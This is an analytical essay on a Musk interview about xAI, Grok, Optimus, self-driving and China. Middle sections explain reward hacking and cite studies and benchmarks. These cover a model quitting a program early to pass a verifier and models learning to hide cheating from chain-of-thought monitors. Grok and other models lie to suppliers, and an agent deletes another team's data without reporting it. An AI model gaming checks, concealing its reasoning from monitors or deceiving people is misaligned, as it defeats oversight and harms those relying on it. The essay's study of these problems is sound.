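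Musk left out the rest of von Braun's service to the regime. Von Braun joined the Nazi Party in 1937 and the SS in 1940, rising to the equivalent of major. After his release he went back to the V-2, which Germany began firing at Paris and London that September. The missiles killed roughly 5,000 people, and at least 10,000 concentration camp prisoners died producing them. Von Braun knew about the forced labor. In an August 1944 letter, he described going to Buchenwald to look for skilled prisoners for the factory.

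Patel's example was also wrong. He called Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, "an enthusiastic Nazi", but Heisenberg never joined the party. In 1937 an SS newspaper attacked him as a "white Jew" for teaching Einstein's physics, and the SS investigated him for about a year before Himmler cleared him. Heisenberg was a nationalist who chose to stay in Germany, worked on the wartime uranium project and lectured in occupied countries. Historians still argue about how much he wanted Germany to win the war.

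Pascual Jordan would have been a better example for Patel's argument. He helped Heisenberg create quantum mechanics, joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and defended relativity against Nazis who wanted to ban it as Jewish. Musk is right that ideology can damage science, and he could cite Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, Nobel laureates whose Nazi beliefs corrupted their physics and who led the campaign against relativity. But Jordan did sound physics while holding terrible political views, and an AI could presumably do the same.

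Mowshowitz didn't check either story. He took Musk to mean that of course such men worked for the Nazis, since they had no other way to do physics. He agreed that these governments were happy for physicists to care about rockets going up and to treat where they came down as "not their department", an allusion to Tom Lehrer's song about von Braun. He concluded, "Alignment prospects not looking so good for xAI". The joke makes a fair point, because von Braun's engineering was equally useful for bombing London and for reaching the Moon, and other people decided how it was used. When Patel asked why a Grok that was good at physics would care about human consciousness, Musk fell back on the argument that humans are interesting.

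### What HAL was told to do

Musk drew the same lesson from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film that Stanley Kubrick wrote with Arthur C. Clarke. HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills most of the crew and refuses to open the pod bay doors for the last astronaut. According to Musk, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to an alien monolith without telling them about it, so it concluded that it had to deliver them dead. He thinks Clarke was trying to say "don't make the AI lie."

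Mowshowitz instead concludes from the same summary that an AI that delivers dead astronauts has done what people asked for, not what they wanted. He responds "Sorry, what?" because he can't see how Musk gets a rule against lying from that.

Musk is closer to what Clarke wrote. In Clarke's novel, published the same year, HAL has orders to hide the purpose of the mission from the two astronauts who are awake. Clarke writes that the conflict between truth and concealing it gradually destroys HAL's integrity. In the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's creator explains that the secrecy conflicted with HAL's basic purpose, to process information without distorting or hiding it, and caused something like a psychosis.

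But Clarke's HAL kills to avoid being disconnected, not through the reasoning Musk described. The astronauts discuss disconnecting it after it starts making mistakes, and because HAL has never slept, it takes disconnection for death. In the novel it also kills three hibernating crew members who already knew the secret, so keeping them ignorant can't have been the motive. Honest instructions would have spared HAL its conflict, but they wouldn't stop an AI from resisting shutdown for other reasons or carrying out an order in a way nobody wanted.

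### Passing the test without doing the work

Patel pointed out that most of the computing used in training has little to do with politics. Much of it goes into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program called a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model is reward hacking when it earns the score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure.

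Suppose a model has to repair a program, and a verifier runs 100 tests on it. A program that ends normally returns the code 0, so the verifier gives 1 point if the test run returns 0 and nothing otherwise. An honest repair that passes 97 tests earns nothing, because the three failures make the run return 1. The model then tries adding a line that makes the program quit with code 0 before the first test, and it earns the point because no test has run and failed. Training reinforces the trick even though the program is still broken.

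*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI found a model doing almost exactly this during training. Patel worried that people can catch such tricks now but may not be able to once AI does work they can't follow, such as designing SpaceX's next engine. The AI could then earn its reward by persuading them that a bad design was good.

Musk told Patel that "reality is the best verifier". This is a good answer for an engine, because quitting early can't make an engine produce thrust. But Patel replied that an AI could fool "our ability to tell what it did with reality". Musk said that people fool each other all the time, and complained about constant propaganda. That is true, but it doesn't make deception by an AI any less dangerous.

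Researchers had already seen a simple case of what Patel described. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments of short videos as the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. Volkswagen's engineers similarly fooled regulators, even though the regulators relied on physical measurements of the exhaust. The cars' software recognized an emissions test and reduced emissions until the test ended. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

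A physical test also covers only what somebody thought to measure. A ten-minute run on a test stand won't show whether an engine will crack on its thirtieth flight. Grok also does a lot of work, such as legal research, that no experiment can check. Musk's proposal would catch many lies about whether a machine works, which is valuable, but an AI could still lie about side effects, its intentions or what it had done along the way.

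### Debugging a mind

When Patel asked how xAI would solve reward hacking, Musk proposed interpretability tools to "look inside the mind of the AI" and praised Anthropic's work on them. He wants debuggers that trace a mistake or an attempted deception to individual neurons if necessary, and then to the stage of training that caused it. He compared this to stepping through a C++ program to find where somebody typed one equals sign instead of two, and said it was harder with AI but solvable.

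The comparison to debugging C++ makes the job sound easier than it is. A C++ programmer looks for a line that a person wrote, while a language model's behavior comes from numbers that training adjusted automatically. xAI describes Grok 4.6 as part of a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means about 1.5 trillion of these numbers. No single number corresponds to a belief or a plan, so researchers have to look for patterns across many neurons.

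Researchers have had some success in detecting the sort of deception Musk wants to catch. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude a hard calculation and a hint about the answer. Claude claimed to work through the calculation, but their tools showed it reasoning backwards from the hint to invent an intermediate step. However, the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

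Wang and colleagues at OpenAI came even closer to Musk's idea in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied models that had become malicious after training on bad advice, much as Betley and colleagues' model had after training on insecure code. They found an internal pattern that grew stronger in those models and traced it to text about morally dubious characters in the original training data. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behavior. The researchers could largely answer Musk's question of whether a fault came from "pre-training data" or a later stage.

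Patel asked why xAI didn't expand this research a hundredfold, since it could afford hundreds of people. Musk began to say that xAI has "several hundred people who…", then broke off to say that he prefers the word engineer to researcher and that AI companies shouldn't call themselves labs. He never said how many people work on the debuggers.

### The most forbidden technique

Mowshowitz's only objection to the debugging plan is that Musk "seems to want to use The Most Forbidden Technique." In a March 2025 essay of that name, he defined the technique as training an AI on the method it uses to produce its output, or on what a tool finds when inspecting that method. He argued that people can train an AI on its output but should never use this technique, because the AI would learn to defeat the tool and they would no longer be able to see how it thinks.

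For example, suppose a model that works honestly solves 60% of its tasks, for an average reward of 0.6, while cheating always earns 1. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and subtracts 1 point whenever it notices cheating. If it catches 90% of the cheating that the model discusses openly, open cheating earns only 0.1 on average. If it catches only 10% of the cheating that the model keeps quiet about, hidden cheating earns 0.9 and becomes the best strategy. Raising the penalty to 5 points would reduce the reward for hidden cheating to 0.5, making honesty better. But if the model then learned to hide its cheating so well that the monitor caught only 2% of it, hidden cheating would earn 0.9 again.

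Baker and colleagues experimented with a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. It sometimes wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a coding task. A second model that read this reasoning caught 95% of the systematic cheating, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalized the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this pressure made the model more capable and better behaved. With more, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, which made the second model nearly useless as a monitor.

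Mowshowitz is therefore right about the danger, but Musk didn't clearly propose the technique. Musk talked about finding where an error began, but never about rewarding Grok for satisfying the debugger. Engineers who find a fault can remove bad data, repair a faulty verifier or add good examples, as Wang and colleagues did. Mowshowitz hedged his claim with "seems", and the interview doesn't support a stronger one.

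Debugging could still cause a milder form of the same problem. If xAI kept retraining Grok until its tools found nothing wrong, it might end up with a model whose faults the tools couldn't detect. A programmer fixing a C++ program doesn't face this risk, because the program doesn't adapt to the debugger. The pressure on Grok would be much weaker than that from a penalty in the reward, because xAI would be choosing among a few finished models instead of adjusting one thousands of times. xAI could reduce it further by reserving some tools for a final check.

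xAI's actual training comes closer to the line than Musk's remarks do. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), an AI judge lowers the reward for training runs that show harmful tendencies. If the judge sees only Grok's answers and actions, this is ordinary training. If it also reads the reasoning, xAI is doing what Mowshowitz warned against. xAI doesn't specify which.

### How often Grok lies and cheats

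When Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The behavior of earlier versions gave reasons for doubt. Grok 4 took posts by X users, including Musk, into account when answering questions, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. In November 2025, Grok's replies to users described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk blamed on manipulative prompts.

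xAI has made deception its main focus among the tendencies that could make a model hard to control, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It measures honesty mainly with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. Testers establish what a model believes, put it under pressure to say something else, and count how often it lies. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time. A week after publishing a safety framework that set a limit of 50%, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out. xAI said the result wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

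xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported that training a model to be honest reduces deception and that xAI had done this with Grok 4.1. The model still lied 46–49% of the time, depending on the mode, slightly more than Grok 4.

The latest figures from the company, now called SpaceXAI, are far lower. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) puts dishonesty at 1.9%. But SpaceXAI now uses a corrected version of MASK that doesn't count obvious role-playing as lying, so nobody can tell how much of the drop is real. The model card also reports that Grok 4.6 makes unsupported claims in 1.7% of its answers to factual questions, and gives in to a user's confident mistake 0.04% of the time. Grok 4.5 did slightly better on all three measures. SpaceXAI also tested Grok 4.5 for "epistemic bias", according to the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, but published no such result for Grok 4.6.

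Outside testers have been less flattering about Grok 4.7, which followed in September 2026. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) reports that it scored 47% for accuracy and 29% for hallucination on a knowledge test from the research firm Artificial Analysis. The hallucination rate covers only the questions Grok failed to get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 15% of all the questions and mostly admitted that it didn't know the answers to the other 38%. This test is harder than SpaceXAI's, so the two hallucination rates aren't comparable.

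Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) clearly illustrates Patel's distinction between knowing the truth and telling it. Andon Labs gave each model $500, a simulated vending machine and a year to make as much money as possible. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had made the number up on purpose. Grok asked one wholesaler, whose real price was $2.55, to match $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that this wholesaler was already charging $2.45. It also lied to rivals, refused most customer refunds and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

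Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers too. Opus quoted prices about a fifth below what it had really paid and said its old distributor had charged them. Andon Labs still judged that Grok misbehaved in more ways than either. Grok made $10,537 on average, more than Opus and less than GPT-6 Sol. The earlier GPT-6 Astra made more than all three and never lied, so lying wasn't necessary to succeed.

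The widest comparison of cheating comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

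| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Only Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors", 2026). Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so Grok doesn't necessarily cheat on half of its everyday work. But every model faced the same scenarios, and Opus 5.5, released at about the same time, cheated one-twelfth as often. InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. That fits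 Musk's theory that dishonesty spreads, and it makes Grok's score more worrying.

Models other than Grok also cheat. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that all five models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Grok wasn't among the five. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes beyond the scope of the task. It detects much of this with an AI monitor that reads each model's reasoning as well as its actions. The monitor would work less well on models that had learned not to mention cheating in their reasoning.

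SpaceXAI published no cheating rate for Grok 4.6, but its engineers know about the problem. The company's internal test of how well Grok can help them with their daily work includes diagnosing reward hacking in training runs.

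## Whether xAI will build digital workers and robots first

Grok's honesty also matters commercially, because xAI plans to sell AI as labor. Musk told Patel and Collison that he would "be surprised" if nobody had solved "digital human emulation", meaning AI that can do anything a person can do at a computer, by the end of 2026. He argued that until robots arrive, AI can only move electrons or make people more productive, so a full emulator is the most useful thing anyone can build. xAI calls its version Macrohard, a joke about Microsoft.

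Patel put xAI's revenue at about $1 billion, against $20 billion for OpenAI and $10 billion for Anthropic, and asked how it would catch up. Musk replied that whoever unlocks the digital human will have "access to trillions of dollars of revenue". He said the most valuable companies already make only files, since Nvidia sends its chip designs to Taiwan and Apple sends its phone designs to China, and that an AI that could produce such files would be worth as much as those companies.

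Musk would start with customer service, which he put at about 1% of the world economy, or close to a trillion dollars. Software companies struggle to sell to call centers because they have to connect their product to each client's old systems. An emulator would skip that step by using the same screens and apps as the person it replaces. xAI would then take on harder work, such as running 10,000 copies of a chip design program at once.

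Musk said there would be "no barriers to entry" in customer service, but his competitors wouldn't face any either. If emulated agents did the work for a tenth of today's price, a trillion-dollar market would shrink to $100 billion, and all the companies selling such agents would have to share it. Nvidia's chip design files are valuable because nobody else can make them, and that would change if every AI company had an emulator that could design chips.

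### Why xAI in particular

Musk admitted that "everyone's gonna do it", so Patel kept asking how xAI would win. Musk answered that xAI would follow the path Tesla took to self-driving, with the AI "driving a computer screen" instead of a car. Patel objected that every AI company already tries data and algorithms. Collison guessed that xAI planned to train on vast amounts of human behavior, but Musk joked that he would need at least three more Guinnesses before giving away his secrets.

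Mowshowitz replies that none of this explains "why xAI would be the ones to unlock this". The comparison with Tesla even counts against Musk, because Tesla could learn from millions of customers whose cars recorded their surroundings and how the driver responded, and xAI has no similar source of data from office computers. Microsoft and Google, whose software many offices already use, seem better placed to collect that kind of data, if their customers allowed it.

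Musk has a better answer than the one he gave. If every leading company can build a digital worker, the advantage goes to whoever can run the most copies. That takes chips, power and buildings, and Musk's companies put up buildings very fast. xAI says it built its first data center in Memphis in 122 days. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Tesla began building an Optimus factory in Texas at the end of March 2026 and had most of its steel frame standing less than six months later.

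That is an advantage, but a limited one while TeraFab is unfinished and Musk has to compete with his rivals for chips. A finished building is also of little use if the product isn't ready, which was roughly the situation with Optimus in late 2026.

### What the revenue would be for

Mowshowitz thinks revenue is the wrong thing to focus on. AI that could do everything a person can do at a computer could also do AI research, so it could improve itself. He equates digital humans with the singularity, the point at which technology advances too fast for anyone to foresee the results, and adds that "probably everyone dies". He asks "what use is your SpaceX stock?" if people died or lost control, and he wouldn't much care about a company's business plan even if they survived and stayed in charge.

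Musk agrees with more of this than his talk of revenue suggests. He calls AI a "supersonic tsunami" and expects companies made up entirely of AI and robots to outperform any company with people in it. He told Patel that skyscrapers full of clerks once did calculations that a laptop can now do with a spreadsheet, and that having people calculate some of the cells would make the spreadsheet worse.

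Musk could fairly reply that a company needs money to get that far. "Those GPUs don't pay for themselves," he said of his rivals, and an emulator good enough for call centers might earn a lot before anyone had one that could do research. But he moves back and forth between these two kinds of AI. Customer service needs only average ability, which makes the goal sound close, while the trillions depend on an AI that can match Nvidia's best engineers. Mowshowitz's objection applies to the more capable AI, but it makes sense to discuss revenue for the call-center one.

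### The infinite money glitch

Musk calls Optimus the "infinite money glitch", after video game bugs that let players collect unlimited coins. He says a robot's usefulness is roughly its intelligence times the power of its chips times the dexterity of its body, and that all three are growing exponentially. If each doubled every year, usefulness would grow eightfold every year. Robots could then build more robots, so their number would grow faster as each one became more useful.

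The table shows how this could work, with invented numbers. Tesla starts with 1,000 robots. Each builds a tenth of a robot in the first year, and that rate rises eightfold every year. In the last column, suppliers can provide materials for only 50,000 new robots a year.

| Year | Robots built per robot | Robots at year's end | With limited materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
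| 2 | 0.8 | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 14,700 | 14,700 |
| 4 | 51.2 | 765,000 | 64,700 |

The last column illustrates Collison's objection. He said labor is only one of the things a factory needs, and if land or copper runs short, the glitch isn't quite infinite. Musk conceded this at once but still expected robots to make the economy many orders of magnitude larger, perhaps by a factor of a million. Even if robots also dug the mines and built the refineries, as he could argue, they would still need energy, permits and years to open a mine, so growth would depend on whichever of these was slowest.

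Because these factors multiply, a loss in one can cancel a gain in another. A robot that becomes ten times as intelligent is no more useful if its hands do a tenth as much work before they break. And robots can sustain their own production only when they can do nearly all the work of making robots. Musk guessed that the current Optimus could do 10–20% of the human work in a Tesla factory. At 20%, the same number of people could produce at most 25% more, because they would still have to do the other 80%.

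Nobody sells the motors, gears or electronics that Optimus needs, so Tesla has to design them all, and Musk expected output to start "agonizingly slow" before growing quickly. Mowshowitz mostly makes fun of the phrase "infinite money glitch", which he calls an odd name for the singularity.

### Operating a robot from a computer

Musk treats digital workers and robots as separate steps because, he says, emulation is "the most you can do until you have physical robots". Mowshowitz answers that we already have robots and only lack the ability to control them properly. He argues that an AI that could do anything a person can do with a computer could operate a robot remotely "like it was a video game".

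The logic is sound, since people already control robots and cars remotely. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots mingled with guests and served drinks with help from remote human operators. Tesla staff also remotely move Cybercabs, its self-driving taxis, when they get stuck, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). To do everything a person does at a computer, Musk's digital human would have to be able to do both jobs.

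Mowshowitz is right that emulation would solve much of the control problem, but remote control would not solve everything. An AI that looks at a screen, thinks for several seconds and then clicks could handle insurance claims but would react too slowly to keep a robot from dropping a cup. Operators also see through cameras and feel little of what the robot touches. Robots would still need better hands, since no operator can make a fragile hand last longer, and Musk said that the hand is harder to engineer than the rest of the robot's body.

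Patel raised a different problem with training. Tesla trained its driving software on data from millions of cars that customers had bought anyway, but nobody will buy robots that don't work yet. An arm and hand also have dozens of joints to control, while a car only steers, speeds up and slows down. Musk replied, "That's a good point," but he still thinks the task is similar because a robot, like a Tesla, has to learn which details to ignore. A Tesla turns 1.5 gigabytes of video a second into 2 kilobytes of commands.

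To replace the missing data, he plans an "Optimus Academy" where 10,000 to 30,000 real robots would practice tasks while millions more practice in a physically accurate simulation. Robots trained only in simulation tend to fail when real objects slip or bend in ways the software didn't model. The real robots would reveal those errors so that Tesla could correct the simulator.

Mowshowitz writes "I think I basically buy it", but he doesn't see why Musk would have an advantage. Other companies can build simulators and practice halls too, and if digital humans existed, they could help any robot maker do the same. Musk answered that Optimus would be more capable than cheap Chinese robots such as Unitree's, which Patel said sell for $6,000 to $13,000.

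### The forecast as its deadline arrives

The deadline for Musk's forecast about computer work is less than four weeks away. The forecast was very bold when he made it. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. In its first results, from October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard that a client would accept.

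Models have improved a lot since then, but they still can't do everything. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports the research group Epoch AI's tests of six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when graded by hand against that standard.

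On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious flaw in a worker meant to work unsupervised. But two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor had.

Epoch's tasks are hard, and a model that fails them might still make an excellent customer service agent. Programming is closer to what most companies would pay for. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which judges AI-written changes by whether the person in charge of a project would accept them. Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 in November, the best in its comparison. That is good enough to be very useful, but a company wouldn't keep a human programmer for long if it had to reject half of their work.

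Musk's forecast looks almost certain to fail because he promised "anything that a human with access to a computer could do". His August forecast was for the end of 2027, which suggests he has changed his mind. A weaker version, in which AI does a large part of many office jobs, has come true, mostly thanks to his rivals.

### What became of Macrohard

Macrohard ran into trouble within weeks of the interview. Toby Pohlen left xAI shortly after Musk put him in charge of the project, and xAI paused it, according to Fortune (2026). By mid-March, nine of Musk's eleven cofounders had left, along with about a dozen senior engineers. Musk called the departures part of a reorganization. Mowshowitz was less alarmed by the cofounders leaving than by the state of the company, because being a "cofounder" had meant very different things for different people and they could now leave with SpaceX shares.

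Musk then revived Macrohard as a joint project with Tesla, which had its own office agent, Digital Optimus. Knobloch explains in *Macrohard* that Grok acts as the "navigator" that directs the work, while Tesla's agent operates the computer. According to Molla in *Tesla accelerates AI agent push as xAI's Macrohard falters*, xAI had trained Macrohard on screenshots, whereas Digital Optimus processes the screen continuously, as a Tesla processes the road.

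This is at least part of the "Tesla path" that Musk wouldn't explain in February. It could help with work where the screen keeps changing, and an agent that reacts quickly enough could also operate a robot. It helps less with the weaknesses Epoch found, because watching the screen more often doesn't help a model choose better research ideas. Digital Today (2026) reported a new target of September or October 2026.

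### Where xAI stands

xAI, now SpaceXAI, may soon change its name again. Musk promised to call it SpaceXSI after President Trump ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Uko (2026), in *Elon Musk pledges SpaceXSI rebrand after Trump's executive order*.

Mowshowitz calls xAI a "technological failure", though a commercial success because investors funded it and SpaceX bought it. He thinks it tried to imitate OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by chasing test scores, and hoped to overtake them with more computing power, edgier products and Musk's genius. He quotes a former employee who told The Verge that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase".

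Grok was still behind at the end of 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index of model intelligence. According to Cross's report, Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on coding and 19.6% on legal work, which leaves it far from able to do general office work. It also has a record of cheating in tests, so a company would hesitate to give it access to its accounts.

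OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $50 billion by the end of November, according to The Wall Street Journal, two and a half times the figure Patel gave in February. Musk treats such sums as tiny compared with what digital humans will earn, but his rivals are already using them to fund their next models.

SpaceX has also rented data center capacity to some of those rivals. This supports the idea that Musk's advantage lies in hardware, because his competitors wouldn't rent from him if they could build fast enough themselves. Renting is also a sensible hedge, because SpaceX earns money whichever model wins. But Grok can't use the chips that rivals rent, so renting them out would be a strange choice if Musk really expected Grok to unlock trillions of dollars within months.

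### Has Tesla solved self-driving?

Musk's plan for xAI assumes that Tesla has "solved" self-driving. Mowshowitz wrote that it was "decent but it doesn't seem solved." That was fair in February 2026, when Tesla had only just begun offering the public rides in Austin without a safety monitor in the car. In June, it was still running its citywide service there with only about 20 such cars, according to 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*. Musk had wanted 500 by the end of 2025. Texas had 42 registered Tesla robotaxis and 577 from Waymo, the Google sister company that leads the US market.

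Tesla's driverless service has grown quickly since then. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July and passed a million by 3 September. Also on 3 September, Tesla put the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), an account of Tesla's third-quarter results, puts the total at nearly two million miles by the end of September, growing by at least 10% a week.

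On 2 December Tesla announced ten million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't say whether this includes miles with a monitor on board. Driverless miles alone could account for the total if they grew about 20% a week, from two million to ten million in nine weeks, but a mix of driverless and monitored miles seems at least as likely. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles by August.

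The size of the fleet is also uncertain. Kothari cites a count of more than 1,300 vehicles from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines public data with reports from users. But a car in the fleet isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Only eight cars were active in Austin over a week in late September, after a brief surge for the Cybercab launch, according to Lambert's *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (2026).

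Tesla may still overtake Waymo. It uses one learned system to turn camera images into driving commands, and Paxton (2026), in *Cybercab Scale-up*, thinks this could let it enter new cities much faster. He notes that Wayve, which uses a similar approach, drove through 90 cities in 90 days. Tesla's service is also about 18 months old, while Waymo took ten years to reach its first ten million miles.

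But a company has solved self-driving only when its cars can drive almost anywhere unsupervised. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser, and the 1.74 million subscribers to its self-driving software have to supervise it. Musk told shareholders on 3 December that Tesla hadn't finished the software that would let an owner free a stuck Cybercab. Mowshowitz's verdict therefore still holds, though Tesla is closer to solving self-driving than it was in February.

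Waymo offered driverless rides to the public years before Tesla did, and Tesla is still catching up. If xAI follows Tesla's path with digital workers, it may eventually build them, but it probably won't be first.

### How many robots, and what they do

Musk told his interviewers that Optimus already had a hand that could move in all the ways a human hand can, and that the third version was suited to making about a million robots a year. Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in May 2026 and gave their space in its Fremont factory to Optimus. Output of the robot rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, according to a report by The Information summarized in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026).

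Tesla doesn't publish the total number of humanoid robots it has made. If it made 300 to 500 a week from August to the end of November, it would have built about 5,000 to 8,500. Musk's target of a million a year would take about 20,000 a week, at least 40 times that rate. Managers were hoping for a little over 1,000 a week by the end of 2026.

Most of these robots don't do useful work yet. Tesla uses them mainly for testing, training and collecting data, which fits the plan for the Optimus Academy. Some work in its factories, but only under supervision, in restricted areas, and on tasks engineers have programmed. They can't generalize from one job to another. Their hands are fragile, and suppliers struggle to maintain quality at volume. Tesla won't sell the third version, despite what Musk said in February, because the commercial robot has to meet stricter durability standards.

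In October Tesla announced that production had begun and that its first robots of mass-production quality had left the line. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Musk lowered expectations on the same occasion. He said that other companies wouldn't receive robots until about the end of 2027, and that the AI, mechanical reliability and working life all needed improvement. Optimus has around 10,000 parts, so a shortage of just one can hold up the whole line. Musk promised that within a month or two he would show it doing tasks nobody had programmed.

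Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that rivals such as XPeng in China and Boston Dynamics in the United States face the same hurdles. Tesla could therefore still be the first to build a useful humanoid. Its ability to build thousands of robots for practice may help, since a company with a few dozen can't collect as much data. At the December shareholder meeting, Musk again said he expected Tesla to make useful robots at scale around the last quarter of 2027. The glitch can't start until robots can do most of the work of building other robots, and Tesla will be spending money on Optimus until then.

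## Whether China wins unless America builds robots

Besides the money, Musk wants robots because he thinks America has no other way to keep up with China. He told Patel and Collison that China "will utterly dominate" unless the United States produces some breakthrough.

In Collison's transcript, Musk first argues that China has about four times America's population, and that its people work harder and may also produce more each. He compares America to a sports team that has grown complacent from winning for so long. Even if each person were equally productive, he argues, America would do only a quarter as much as China, and waiting won't help because American births have been below replacement level since about 1971.

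He then turned to energy and metals, which every manufactured product depends on. He estimated that China refines twice as much ore as the rest of the world combined. He expected China to generate more than three times as much electricity as America in 2026, and he considers electricity "a good proxy for the real economy". He concluded that America can't win with humans but might with robots.

Mowshowitz agrees that America should expand its electricity supply and remove any barrier to doing so unless removing it would be very bad for the environment. He finds it odd that Musk then doubted the government could do much, since Musk had just agreed that the solar tariffs were a problem and soon agreed that ore refining deserved government help.

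Mowshowitz rejects most of the rest of Musk's argument, telling him, "Please consult your local economist, sir." He objects that China has very low fertility and massive youth unemployment, and that plenty of foreigners would love to come to America and take the jobs Musk can't fill. He says Musk has "terminal hardware manufacturing brain", apparently meaning that Musk judges an economy by its factories.

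### People and births

Musk is right about the population. China had 1,405 million people at the end of 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Axios' *China on track for massive population decline* (2025) gives 343 million for the United States, so China has about 4.1 times as many people.

Birth rates favor America, though. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime if current birth rates at each age held, and a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. The American rate was 1.57 in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation reported by To Vima. Caixin Global (2026) puts China's at about 0.96. At those rates, each new generation would be about three-quarters the size of the last in America and less than half in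 China.

Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory counted 3.6 million American births in 2025 in *Births*, while China had 7.9 million. China has four times as many people as America but only 2.2 times as many births. Musk warned that America is close to having more deaths than births, but China already had 3.4 million more deaths than births that year. The United Nations projects that China will have 633 million people in 2100, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts, and that the United States will have 421 million, according to Population Connection. Most of the American growth would come from immigration.

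Mowshowitz is right about fertility, but Musk was talking about the next few years, and birth rates affect the workforce too slowly to matter by then. A child born in 2025 won't look for a job until the 2040s. America's own birth rate, which Musk brought up, won't matter in those few years either.

Youth unemployment is a better objection. Official figures reproduced in 东方财富网's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) put China's urban unemployment rate in October 2026 at 17.2% for ages 16 to 24 and 3.9% for ages 30 to 59. August's youth rate of 18.9% was a record, according to Cheng's *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026), though an older method that counted students gave 21.3% in 2023. The American rate for ages 16 to 24 was 9.1% in July, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Unemployment Among Youth* (2026).

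Musk could reply that idle young people are spare labor, which he says America lacks. But if China can't find work for the people it has, a shortage of people isn't limiting its output, and having four times as many people as America won't let it produce four times as much.

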